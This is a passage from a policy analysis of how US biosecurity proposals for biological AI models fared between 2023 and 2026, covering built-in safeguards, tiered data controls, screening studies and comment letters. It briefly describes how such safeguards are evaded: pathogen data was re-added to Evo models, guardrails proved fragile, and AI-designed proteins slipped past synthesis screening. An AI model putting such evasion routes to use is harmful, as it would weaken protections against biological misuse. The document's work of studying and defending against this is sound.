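In June 2025, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A call for built-in biosecurity safeguards for generative AI tools*, turned to the software that Baker and Church had wanted to protect from heavy regulation. Writing in *Nature Biotechnology*, they asked developers to build protection into the tools themselves. They discussed several techniques:

- Watermarking hides a pattern in each design so that investigators can trace it. One system for protein models embeds a code of up to 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion different codes.
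- Alignment trains a model to avoid producing harmful designs.
- Unlearning removes particular dangerous knowledge from a model after training.
- Monitoring agents, which are themselves AI systems, check requests and outputs and block suspicious ones.

Wang and colleagues described these technologies as "largely conceptual and under-developed" and accepted that safeguards could raise costs and make models perform worse. They asked mainly for more research, shared tests, standard risk assessments and monitoring for new threats, and did not propose a particular law or give any agency a task. Three of them disclosed that they had invented some of the technologies in the article, for which Princeton and Stanford had filed patent applications. Safeguards can therefore benefit academic designers as well as burden them.

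Three of the 13 authors listed government affiliations. Alvaro Velasquez was at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and Stephanie Guerra and Sheng Lin-Gibson were at NIST. Lin-Gibson heads the division that covers synthetic biology, according to NIST's *Sheng Lin-Gibson*. Guerra had come from the White House, where a staff list from OSTP (2023) shows her as an assistant director for health security in October 2023, the month Biden ordered the screening framework.

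Coauthorship gives closer access than any meeting, because the officials put their names to the argument. It also makes influence harder to trace, since Guerra and Lin-Gibson may have taken the academics' ideas back to NIST or brought NIST's concerns to the academics. NIST lists the article among its publications (Wang et al.), but government scientists publish a great deal that never becomes policy. The article's only disclaimer about NIST is that naming a piece of software does not mean the agency recommends it.

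The main federal policies of 2026 did not adopt the proposal, and they largely leave model development unregulated. The technical case for requiring safeguards has also remained weak. In *Generative AI for Biosciences* (2025), a follow-up four months later, Wang, Church and others acknowledged that existing guardrails are fragile and that users can get around them. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that alignment methods for general-purpose models transfer poorly to biological ones. They also report an analysis in which 61.5% of the biological tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source, which means anyone can download them and try to remove any safeguards. These findings would give officials good reason to fund research before writing a rule.

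### Controls on a small class of biological data

Developers can also leave dangerous data out of a model's training, but other people can put it back. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans from the DNA data used to train the model. Within a month of its publication, a user had reintroduced pathogen data and posted the result online, according to Rice University. Scientists discussed the case at the Asilomar anniversary meeting in California in February 2025, which more than 300 people attended, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*.

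The meeting led to 27 published statements, which the organisers called entreaties, whereas the 1975 conference had ended with one agreed text. Participants spent three months drafting statements, and the organisers accepted any that at least 10% of attendees endorsed. More than 100 researchers, perhaps a third of those who had attended, endorsed the one on AI. It put forward measures for consideration, including built-in safeguards, better screening, the confidential log and "data access levels" modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories.

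A smaller group then worked out what such levels might contain and published the proposal in *Science* in February 2026 as *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026). Michael Imperiale and Russ Altman, two of the three scientists who had led the AI statement, were co-authors. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, but they had actually endorsed the Asilomar statement the year before. A person can support controls on dangerous data without accepting these particular tiers. The error matters when officials judge a proposal by its number of supporters.

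The details are in a companion paper for a machine learning workshop. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels:

- Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions.
- Level 1 covers general data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.
- Level 2 covers data on how viruses that could cause pandemics in animals spread to new hosts or escape detection.
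- Level 3 covers data on traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect people.
- Level 4 covers data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the known natural forms.

Controls would tighten with each level. A data provider might log who downloads a file, limit how much one person can take, or watch for odd behaviour. The most sensitive data would stay in a "trusted research environment", where approved scientists send their code to the data and only checked results leave. Health researchers already study patient records this way. The restrictions would apply only to newly created data, because nobody can withdraw data that is already on the internet.

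The framework assumes, as its authors acknowledge, that an AI model needs data on what a virus does, beyond its genetic sequence, to learn the most worrying abilities. If models can infer those traits from sequences alone, the tiers would have to change. This is a real possibility, since Bloomfield and colleagues note that several models already use sequence data to predict how well a virus will thrive. An American rule also would not bind laboratories in other countries that chose to publish such data.

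#### The objection from open science

Scientists who favour open data worry that controls would cause delay when speed matters most. A University of Virginia blogger who admires the proposal applied it to early 2020 in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Researchers shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, before most governments had begun to respond. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus entered human cells, and vaccine companies were choosing candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that work would probably have fallen into levels 3 and 4, and even the genome might have counted as level 1.

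Bloomfield and colleagues had anticipated the point. They want governments to lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak. They also reply that most data would stay open, that scientists already accept limits on access to health records, and that officials might otherwise impose cruder rules in a hurry after a scare. Designers in particular should find it appealing that, if the data needed to make a model dangerous are controlled, there is less reason to object to a laboratory releasing the model openly.

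These answers are good on the principle but not on the timing. In January 2020 nobody knew how serious the outbreak was, and an expert panel would have had to decide before the evidence came in. Governments could lift restrictions automatically whenever a new virus starts infecting people, and let the panel reimpose them later. That would protect the emergency response, but it would also release data on the kind of virus the framework is meant to cover.

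#### The bill in Congress

The idea has reached Congress in a looser form. On 11 June 2026, Senator Todd Young, a Republican, and three colleagues from both parties introduced the *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026*. The bill would have the Energy Department pay a national laboratory to create a single entry point to biological data, especially data from federally funded research. It would authorise $500 million over five years. The system would need "tiered levels of cybersecurity safeguards and access controls" based on how sensitive the data are.

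The dates suggest that the tiers did not come from the scientists' proposal, although they resemble it. Office of Senator Todd Young (2026) attributes the bill to a key recommendation in the April 2025 report of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Young leads. Axios (2025) described the planned bill in August 2025, six months before the *Science* article. By December 2025, the article's senior author, Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, was urging Congress to advance the legislation, so she was supporting an idea that senators already had.

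The bill also has a different purpose. Its sponsors mainly want American researchers to have more and better data for AI, and they want to keep that data from adversarial countries. The safeguards would protect data inside the system or connected to it, whereas Pannu told Axios that she worried mainly about data that scientists post online for anonymous download. The bill does not mention the five levels. A planned advisory board would have a chair and 11 other members, including four from industry and two from universities, but only one of the 11 would have to be an expert in biosecurity research.

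A similar shift is visible among engineering biologists. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, a memo for EBRC, Judd (2026) proposed "managed access" to biological data, but he began by complaining that American data are scattered and hard to combine. Access controls seem to win support more easily in a plan to share data than in one to restrict it.

The data proposal has therefore been taken up in the limited sense that a bill contains tiered access, though the credit goes to the commission. The bill had been introduced and referred to a committee but had gone no further, according to AIP's tracker entry, *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026). Pannu had also asked Congress to have OSTP write a framework for data controls, but the Congressional Research Service's survey of federal action in November 2026 includes no such framework.

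### Microsoft's study of screening software

An article can also affect policy by reporting measurements that show a gap in an existing safeguard. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues found that AI-designed versions of harmful proteins could get past DNA suppliers' screening software. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had started the work with his colleague Bruce Wittmann and David Baker while preparing for the Seattle summit, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025). The summit's most concrete result may therefore have come two years later, through a company with the money and staff to follow up a question that came out of the summit.

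Officials and their advisers knew of the study before it appeared in *Science*, because the team had posted a preprint in December 2024. The National Academies cited the preprint in their 2025 report, as did Wang and colleagues, including the two NIST authors. Lin-Gibson later co-wrote *Beyond Sequence Similarity* (Able, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) with Horvitz, Wittmann and others. The paper argues for screening DNA by function as well as by sequence similarity. Pannu cited the *Science* version in her written testimony to a House subcommittee in December 2025.

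Lawmakers' own documents cite fewer journal articles. The data bill cites no studies, which is normal for legislation. The Congressional Research Service attributes its warning about AI-designed sequences to NIST.

NIST had its own reasons to work on screening. It had signed an agreement with EBRC to develop screening tools against the misuse of AI, which it presented as part of its work under Biden's 2023 order. That order was no longer in force when the study appeared in *Science*. The November 2026 policy assigns NIST to write standards and tests for screening, which fits the study, but the agency was an obvious choice anyway. The evidence therefore shows access to federal policymakers but not influence on the policy, since other causes could easily explain the match.

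The study had a much clearer effect outside government. Microsoft reports that a team from several sectors developed and deployed updated screening software in response, without needing a new law. It also reports that the project led to a modified approach to peer review, since openly describing a security hole can help someone exploit it. Of the four proposals and findings, this is the only one with good evidence that it changed a safeguard, and the people who made the change were mostly those who ran the safeguard.

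### Articles by designers and by specialists

Biosecurity specialists use journals more as a lobbying tool. *AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, *Science*, August 2024) argued for government oversight of biological AI models. It proposed that governments evaluate models before release if they were trained on large amounts of biological data or on especially sensitive data. Bloomfield, Pannu and their colleagues came from the Johns Hopkins center, Fordham's law school and Stanford, and none listed a protein design laboratory as an affiliation. Anita Cicero, a co-author and the center's deputy director, argued that voluntary testing by developers was "important but cannot stand alone" (Axios, *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules*, 2024).

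This request was more specific than anything in the designers' two articles because it gave governments a task and a point at which to carry it out. The authors also continued to work on the issue. A publication list from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security shows a response to NIST in February 2024, further articles that year and testimony in December 2025. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and others set out which abilities governments should look for. The Center's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)* (2025) is a one-page brief for readers with less time, with a staff member's email address at the top. Few academic designers could sustain such a campaign, since they, like Baker and Church, have laboratories to run.

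The specialists kept asking but did not get what they wanted. In August 2024 they in effect asked the government to extend the reporting duty in Biden's order, which Trump revoked five months later. In December 2025 Pannu was still asking Congress to give CAISI the authority and money to evaluate biological models. The 2024 article helped the specialists gain access to policymakers, through the hearing and the contacts around it, but the government did not adopt its proposals. The designers' preference for leaving models alone prevailed on this question, although the change of president explains that better than an editorial in *Science* does.

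The two kinds of article also depend on each other. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues cited Baker and Church's editorial to show that the scientists who build biological models recognise the danger themselves. In her testimony, Pannu cited the designers' 2024 commitments as evidence that researchers support screening. A Nobel laureate's warning gives credibility to a specialist who wants a rule, but the laureate has no say in how the warning is used. Baker and Church had cautioned against restrictive AI regulation, and seven months later Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues used the editorial to support their case for governments to test models before release.

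## What did comment letters to federal agencies achieve between 2023 and early 2025?

When a federal agency asks for comments, anyone can send a letter, so scientists don't need a personal invitation or an editor's approval. But the agency usually doesn't have to do anything in response. After Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, several agencies asked for comments that touched on biology, and in late 2024 one of them directed its questions to the people who build biological AI models.

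### How a request for information works

A request for information (RFI) begins with a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. The notice contains the agency's questions, a deadline and the number of a docket, a file on regulations.gov where people upload their comments and anyone can read them. Agency staff then decide how much of the material to use. They need not reply, publish a summary or take any further action on the subject.

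Commenters have more power when an agency proposes a rule than when it issues a request for information (RFI), which creates no rule for a court to strike down. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a binding rule normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and explain its final version. Courts require that explanation to answer the significant comments, and they can strike down the rule if it doesn't. A laboratory that objects to a proposed rule therefore has some leverage even when officials disagree with it.

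Agencies have made little use of rulemaking in this field, so officials seldom have to respond to comments from researchers. The Congressional Research Service notes that no single federal law governs biosafety and biosecurity. Apart from the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers certain pathogens and toxins, oversight relies on a mixture of laws, guidance and self-governance. Compliance with the 2024 screening framework, for example, was a condition of funding.

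Agencies also invite comments on draft guidance. They don't have to answer these either, but anyone can compare the draft with the revised version, which makes influence easier to detect.

### Seven requests that touched biology

At least seven requests between Biden's order and March 2025 raised biological questions:

- NIST asked how it should carry out its tasks under the order (answers in February 2024).
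- The National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked about powerful models whose weights anyone can download (March 2024).
- NIST (2024) asked for comments on several drafts written under the order, including a guide to the risks of generative AI (June 2024).
- The US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the Biden administration had set up at NIST, published draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models (September 2024).
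- The Energy Department asked about its plans for AI in science and security (November 2024).
- AISI asked about chemical and biological AI models (December 2024).
- AISI published a second draft of its misuse guidance (March 2025).

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security answered all seven requests, and EBRC, the engineering biologists' consortium, answered at least the last two. Having staff who can reuse their work helps. For example, the center adapted part of its December letter to AISI from one it had sent to the Energy Department three weeks earlier.

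In June 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) objected that a risk category in NIST's draft guide, "CBRN Information" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), was too narrow. It argued that an automated laboratory that could make a pathogen from scratch would be dangerous even if it gave nobody any information. NIST renamed the category "CBRN Information or Capabilities" in the final guide, published that July. The change is unusually specific, which makes it decent evidence of the letter's influence, although other commenters may have made the same point.

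### What AISI asked in October 2024

AISI's request on biological models, NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), was open from 4 October to 3 December 2024. It covered any AI model that helps to analyse, predict or generate new chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions, and it named protein design tools among the examples. AISI asked 23 questions, many with several parts, on five subjects:

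- how to assess what a model could do in the wrong hands;
- how to reduce the risk of misuse, for instance by managing training data or securing weights;
- what happens when several models work together or run an automated laboratory;
- how the models might strengthen or weaken existing safeguards, such as synthesis screening;
- what research and cooperation the field needs next.

NIST promised to consider every relevant response that met the deadline, but said only that responses "may inform" AISI's approach. It also promised to post them without redaction. This helps transparency, but a scientist who knows of a weakness in a safeguard cannot safely describe it in a public letter.

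The designers already had some standing with AISI. In its notice, AISI cited their 2024 commitments as a sign that scientists were addressing the risks, but did not ask whether the commitments were working. The contact for enquiries was Stephanie Guerra, the former White House official who later co-wrote the *Nature Biotechnology* article on built-in safeguards.

NIST's page about the request, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Issues Request for Information* (2024), does not include the number of comments or a summary of them. In May 2026 the page still described the comment period as open. At least six groups published their own letters, including the Center for AI Policy, which posted its *Comment on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) the day before the deadline.

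### How the designers wrote their letter

Samuel Curtis, the biosecurity fellow at Rosetta Commons, and three scientists at American universities wrote the designers' letter, *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* (Curtis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024). It drew on a roundtable at the Rosetta community's summer conference in August, a workshop at its European conference in Copenhagen in November, and a survey that took about two minutes. The organisers offered the survey at the Copenhagen conference and then shared it online with the wider community. Between 48 and 54 people answered each question reported in the letter, about three quarters of them during the conference. Most respondents were therefore based in Europe, although the request came from an American agency.

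Curtis and colleagues recorded a kind of disagreement that is missing from the published accounts of the Seattle and Washington meetings. About half the respondents had seen at least one publication whose safety or security implications concerned them. Their answers covered the whole range on whether limiting access to design tools for safety is sometimes justified. Most did not believe the reasons developers had so far given for such limits. Some designers suspected that companies use biosecurity as a pretext for protecting commercial interests. For example, they doubted that safety was Google DeepMind's only reason for withholding the weights of AlphaMissense, which predicts the effects of mutations.

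The opinions of about fifty volunteers show that designers disagree about restrictions, which an official could not have learned from the 2024 commitments. The community has hundreds of developers in more than 100 laboratories, so a group of volunteers this small can't be used to estimate what proportion of designers hold each opinion.

Jeffrey Gray, the director of Rosetta Commons, endorsed the letter, but it carried a disclaimer that it did not give the official position of Rosetta Commons, its member institutions or Johns Hopkins University, and did not necessarily represent other members. Rosetta Commons repeated most of this disclaimer on its website. An official could therefore cite the letter as informed opinion from the field, but not as the field's policy. Gray's laboratory is at Johns Hopkins, whose Center for Health Security sent AISI a letter the same day with very different advice.

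### Five letters compared

Three more letters were dated the last day for comments. EBRC's security group and other interested members wrote *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024). Batalis and Venkatram (2024) wrote *RFI Response* at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by frontier AI companies, submitted *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024). The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) was the longest of the five letters, at more than 25 pages.

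| Letter | Evidence of risk | Testing before release | Restricting weights or data | Synthesis screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curtis and colleagues (protein designers) | Largely missing | Only for the models most likely to be dangerous | Wary; academic laboratories would need outside help | A priority |
| EBRC (engineering biologists) | Good tests not yet established | Built around agreed capability thresholds | Doubtful for public data | Strengthen it and test it with AI-designed sequences |
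| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (biosecurity specialists) | Thin, but enough to act on | Yes, for three kinds of model | Yes, for a small share of both | Likely to struggle to keep up |
| Batalis and Venkatram (policy researchers) | Unclear what tests should measure | One option, with drawbacks | Against limiting data | Not discussed by name |
| Frontier Model Forum (AI companies) | More study of threats needed | More research on tests needed | No position | No position |

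#### The evidence of risk

All five groups wanted more research, but they differed on what officials should do in the meantime. Curtis and colleagues wanted any safeguard to rest on empirical evidence and to account for how hard it is to make a biological weapon. The Johns Hopkins center supported earlier action, partly because collecting the evidence can be dangerous. A team that tests whether a model can design a more transmissible virus may end up with a design for one. The center therefore recommended testing with harmless substitutes.

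Batalis and Venkatram raised a more basic objection. The same physics stabilises laboratory proteins, medicines and toxins, so a model that can stabilise the first two can also stabilise the third. A test for harmful designs may then measure little more than how good the model is. The Johns Hopkins center saw this overlap as useful, because developers could reuse the performance tests they already run. The developers of ESM3, a large protein model, had compared a version trained without viral sequences of concern with one trained on all the data. The filtered version was worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but still did well on other proteins. This partly answers the objection by showing that a test can sometimes separate a dangerous ability from general skill.

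The designers and the center also drew opposite lessons from an experiment in which Microsoft researchers asked GPT-4 how to use the Rosetta software. Curtis and colleagues noted that the model mostly repeated existing tutorials, with mistakes, and concluded that it would hardly help a knowledgeable or determined attacker. The center noted that the model gave step-by-step instructions, and wanted officials to test how much language models help people use design tools. The Frontier Model Forum focused mainly on this interaction between language models and design tools. SecureBio later found that a general-purpose OpenAI model could carry out protein design workflows, which supports the center's advice to keep testing more than the designers' reassurance.

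#### Testing before release

The Johns Hopkins center proposed extra scrutiny for a model if its developers claimed a worrying ability, if they had trained it on highly sensitive biological data, or if its training exceeded the threshold of 10²³ operations in Biden's order. Curtis and colleagues called computing power a "flawed proxy" for danger. They pointed out that one of the best models for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins can be trained on an ordinary laptop in minutes. The center agreed that small models could be dangerous, so it did not want officials to rely on the threshold alone. The designers saw the threshold's weakness as a reason to look for a better measure before regulating.

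The center also wanted experts to review risky models before anyone built them, with the power to withhold approval. It wanted private funders to require the same. EBRC suggested a milder version, in which a panel could recommend safeguards if a proposal for public funding might produce a model above a capability threshold. The designers preferred advice to required approval, and asked the government for standard testing kits and expert help at the planning stage. They also suggested that funders favour applicants who used these resources.

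Testing would have been a large change for the field. Curtis and colleagues described four models, including AlphaFold3 and ESM3, whose developers had looked into the risks, but knew of no developer who had decided in advance which results would require a safeguard. The Johns Hopkins center thought that hundreds or even thousands of biological models were publicly available, many from laboratories with little money. It suggested adding funds to research grants to pay for outside testing.

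#### Weights and data

The center proposed government guidelines that would discourage developers from openly publishing models with dangerous abilities, or models that users could easily give such abilities. Legitimate researchers would apply for access. The center cited the DNA model Evo, which outsiders had retrained on viral data within weeks. Outsiders later did the same with its successor, Evo 2.

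Curtis and colleagues objected to this kind of proposal on practical grounds. A small laboratory may be unable to check users year after year, so the model might end up "unavailable to anyone". Scientists also improve one another's models by altering their internal workings, which they cannot do through a website. The designers would accept access controls on academic models only if someone else supported them and other researchers could still develop the models further. There is some room for agreement, because the center also wanted legitimate users to be able to modify models where they needed to, and it expected the vast majority of models to stay open. The remaining disagreement is about how much proof of danger officials need before they impose controls.

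The specialists disagreed about whether to restrict data. The Johns Hopkins center wanted to keep new, highly sensitive data on potential pandemic pathogens out of public databases. Batalis and Venkatram advised against limiting biological data. They warned that if developers remove a whole class of molecules from the training data, the model may have a "blind spot" and be unable to identify what to avoid. They also worried about competition from China, which has a national strategy for collecting such data. EBRC thought controls on public datasets were "likely not feasible" in a field that shares data across borders, and expected some researchers to recreate whatever was withheld. But in the same answer it suggested sorting databases by level of risk, which would make controls easier to introduce.

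#### Synthesis screening

The designers' main positive request was for better screening. They wanted federal grants and competitions to produce tools that could recognise a dangerous protein even if its sequence resembled no known one. But Curtis and colleagues thought it might be more urgent to get every supplier in the world to screen at all and to track orders, and they cited Baker and Church's proposal for a log.

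The Johns Hopkins center was less confident. It argued that new design models appear every week, so screening would always have to stay ahead of them. Microsoft's study of screening software, released as a preprint that same month, partly supports both sides. It exposed the weakness the center feared but also led to better software.

### After the deadline

In the 48 days between the comment deadline and Trump's inauguration, AISI published the second draft of its misuse guidance, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), with a new 16-page appendix on chemical and biological risks. The appendix is about general-purpose models, so it doesn't appear to answer the letters. AISI wrote that protein design models were also important potential sources of risk, but that evaluating them typically involves "other measurement approaches". It had asked the field about those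 approaches in October.

The announcement, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, credits more than 70 experts who had commented on the first draft but does not mention the request on biological models. Some of the appendix does resemble advice in the December letters. For example, AISI recommended testing with harmless viruses, as the Johns Hopkins center had suggested. But the center's letter had arrived only six weeks earlier, and the idea is obvious to anyone who wants to avoid handling dangerous pathogens.

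Comments on the first draft are more likely to have had influence. In September 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) asked AISI to prioritise high-consequence biological risks and to add a section on biological AI models. The second draft discusses biological risk at length in an appendix, especially agents that spread from person to person, but does not cover biological AI models. AISI thanked its commenters as a group, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the appendix was due to this letter.

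Trump revoked Biden's order, under which AISI had written the guidance, five days after the second draft came out. The new administration soon asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, a much broader request that drew 10,068 comments, but the comment period on AISI's draft stayed open. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security commented again in March, in *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). EBRC's *Response to RFI on NIST AISI's Draft Document* (2025) supported the draft and recommended that AISI work with scientists to understand the risks of specialised design tools. AISI had begun to do that with its October request, but EBRC was still asking for it three months after responses to that request were due.

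In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as a move away from regulation and towards innovation and national security. CAISI kept AISI's voluntary testing work with companies, and biosecurity remained one of its subjects. Hopkins explains that the AI Action Plan then gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier AI systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. That task suits the general-purpose models of a few large companies much better than design tools from hundreds of laboratories.

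No federal guidance on biological AI models can be tied to the docket. In March 2026 NIST's website still listed the misuse guidance as a draft. Since then, NIST has listed CAISI work that includes an evaluation of DeepSeek V4, a Chinese general-purpose model, an agreement to help test AI that federal agencies might buy, and a paper on monitoring AI after its release. Some work on biology continued with less publicity. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* mentions a briefing for CAISI staff working on biological standards, and CSIS has urged lawmakers to fund NIST and CAISI's work on AI and biosecurity. The letters may have informed these staff, or Guerra's later article, without any published record of it.

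The absence of guidance suits designers who feared restrictions. But they had also asked for testing kits, screening competitions and paid advisory roles for scientists, and the request led to no announced programme for any of these.

The ideas in the Johns Hopkins letter lasted longer outside AISI than inside it. The letter defined highly sensitive data by combining a type of pathogen with a type of information, such as how easily a virus spreads, and suggested different tiers of access. Fourteen months later in *Science*, researchers including the center's Jassi Pannu published the five Biosecurity Data Levels, which develop the same idea. The center had also asked AISI for guidelines on who should have access to risky models. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) now offers some, including risk levels for tools and ways to verify that users are legitimate,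 but developers don't have to follow it.

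## What became of biosecurity proposals among the 10,068 comments on the AI Action Plan?

AISI's request on biological models produced no policy to compare with the letters, but a broader consultation did. On 6 February 2025, an office at the National Science Foundation asked, on OSTP's behalf, what President Trump's AI Action Plan should contain. In July, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which has a section on biosecurity. Readers can therefore check which requests became policy proposals, though it is harder to tell why.

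### Who commented

The fullest public count of the comments is *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that used AI to sort all 10,068 submissions. About 93% came from individuals. Of those, about 95% concerned AI and copyright, often its effects on artists, and more than 90% were very short and contained little about policy. IFP selected 721 submissions from organisations as the most likely to contain substantive ideas and extracted 4,784 separate recommendations.

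IFP is an advocate as well as an analyst, and it later helped organise the June 2026 letter in favour of mandatory synthesis screening. Its basic counts are probably sound, but it published no error rate for the AI that extracted the recommendations, and it gave details only for popular topics that overlapped with its own interests.

Because of that choice, IFP gave no figure for biology or biosecurity, though it counted 721 recommendations on security (coincidentally also the number of organisations), 605 on evidence of AI's risks and 156 on open-source AI. The security recommendations mostly concerned model weights, chips, data centres and cyberattacks. IFP also sorted commenters by type of organisation, not scientific field, so its analysis does not show whether any protein designers or developers of biological models took part. Academic submissions tended to focus on basic science and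 infrastructure, so any designers who did write may well have asked for computing power and said nothing about biosecurity.

### Two letters from biosecurity specialists

Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025), in *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment*, wrote on behalf of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. They made four requests:

- have AISI "or its equivalent" develop ways to test AI models for biological risks, leading to standards;
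- invest in scientific data and computing;
- keep the 2024 screening framework;
- train more people in both AI and biology.

Hopkins and colleagues clearly tailored their comment to its new audience. They agreed that the government should avoid "excessive regulations", and they argued that independent testing would create a market for American firms. Three months earlier, their center's letter to AISI had asked that experts be able to withhold approval from risky biological models before anyone built them. The new comment dropped that request and asked for guidance on best practice, which would extend the government's policy on dangerous laboratory research to work done on computers. Adapting a request in this way makes it more likely to be adopted, but if government policy later matches the request, the match is weaker evidence of influence.

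The testing proposal was the most detailed. Experts gathered by the center in the summer of 2024 had identified seven AI abilities, such as designing new virus subtypes that evade immunity, that could contribute to the worst biological events. Hopkins and colleagues wanted AISI to build standard tests for these abilities first. They argued that without such guidance, a company might run dozens of expensive tests in search of every conceivable biological danger.

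Hopkins and colleagues had information about screening that few others could give officials. The center runs a website that helps suppliers and customers comply with the framework, and people kept asking it whether the framework was still in force. Hopkins and colleagues expected that fewer suppliers were signing up as a result. They suggested reaffirming the policy, postponing the 26 April deadline by a couple of months, and asking users what guidance they needed.

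Carter and Teran (2025), writing for NTI in *Public Comment*, also supported the screening framework and asked the government to commit to updating it every two years. They wanted a stronger AISI, American leadership abroad on AI safety and screening, and research on safeguards for models trained on biological data and for AI agents that carry out laboratory work. The request for safeguards research concerned protein designers most directly, but it would have placed no duty on them, since Carter and Teran proposed only to study safeguards and try out promising ones with willing developers.

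The frontier AI companies seem to have focused on topics other than biosecurity. IFP found that, as a group, they concentrated on global engagement, infrastructure and deregulation, and avoided the topic of evidence about risks. Some of their biosecurity concerns appear second-hand in the Johns Hopkins letter, which cited the Frontier Model Forum's comment on the need for people with deep expertise in AI and in fields such as biology. The letter also reported that AI companies consistently wanted the government to indicate which biological risks they should test for. The companies had said so in earlier meetings with the Johns Hopkins center and through a consortium that AISI ran.

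### The requests beside the Plan

The biosecurity section of the Plan takes up less than a page and recommends three actions:

- Require every institution that receives federal research funding to use DNA suppliers and synthesis machines with robust screening and customer checks, and enforce this instead of relying on voluntary attestation.
- Have OSTP bring government and industry together to develop a way for suppliers to share data, so that they can spot "potentially fraudulent or malicious customers".
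- Build and update national security tests of AI, through CAISI, national security agencies and research institutions.

The action on tests is not specific to biology. The White House used the same sentence in the preceding section, on frontier models. It also made CAISI the lead there for testing those models for risks that include biological weapons.

| Proposal | Hopkins and colleagues | Carter and Teran | Action Plan |
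|---|---|---|---|
| Screening as a condition of federal funding | Asked | Asked | Included |
| Enforcement in place of suppliers' own attestation | Did not ask | Did not ask | Included |
| Data sharing between DNA suppliers | Did not ask | Did not ask | Included |
| Updates to the screening rules every two years | Did not ask | Asked | Missing |
| Government testing of AI for biological risks | Asked | Asked | Included, mainly for frontier systems |
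| Priority for abilities that could cause mass casualties | Asked | Did not ask | Missing |
| Research on safeguards for biological AI models | Asked for tests and guidance | Asked | Missing from the biosecurity section |
| Investment in scientific data and computing | Asked | Did not ask | Included elsewhere in the Plan |
| Training in both AI and biology | Asked | Did not ask | Partial: recruitment of AI researchers |
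| Wider adoption of screening abroad | Did not ask | Asked | Stated as an aim, with no action attached |

The broad requests were more successful than the specific ones. The White House accepted that screening and testing matter, but left out the two-year updates and the list of priority abilities. It also called for agencies to recruit leading AI researchers, but Hopkins had to urge agencies, in its center's later guide to the Plan, to make sure these recruits also knew some biology. The companies had reportedly wanted an indication of which biological threats matter most, but there is none in the Plan.

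The biosecurity section also contains nothing about protein design tools or other biological AI models. Hopkins argued that a very small number of them deserve the same testing as frontier systems. She named Evo 2, then the largest, with 40 billion parameters. Its developers used 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations to train it, more than 22 times the threshold for biological models in Biden's revoked order. That threshold would have covered hardly any developers in 2023, and it was revoked just before it started to matter. Hopkins wanted CAISI to choose which biological models to evaluate, based on factors such as training data, and then offer their developers voluntary tests.

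The omission was convenient for academic protein designers, and the Plan's section "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI" fits their practice of publishing models openly. But nothing shows that they influenced that section, and many others also wanted open models, including start-ups and technology companies with far more lobbyists.

### Where the matching proposals came from

Hopkins wrote that several of the Plan's provisions were among the center's "main recommendations". The Plan did include them, but her guide also gives good reasons not to conclude that the center influenced it. She notes that the screening requirement and its enforcement mirror Executive Order 14292, which Trump had signed in May, and that the funding condition goes back to Biden's 2023 order. The Commerce Department had already described CAISI's role in testing frontier systems when it announced CAISI in June.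 By the time the Plan came out in July, the government had adopted the two proposals on which the specialists agreed most.

Enforcement is a clear example of a policy that neither letter had requested, and here the administration moved ahead of the biosecurity specialists, at least on paper. In March, neither the Johns Hopkins center nor NTI objected to letting suppliers attest to their own compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) criticised self-attestation and proposed independent tests of how suppliers perform in practice, but the advocacy group sent this advice in July, two months after Trump's order.

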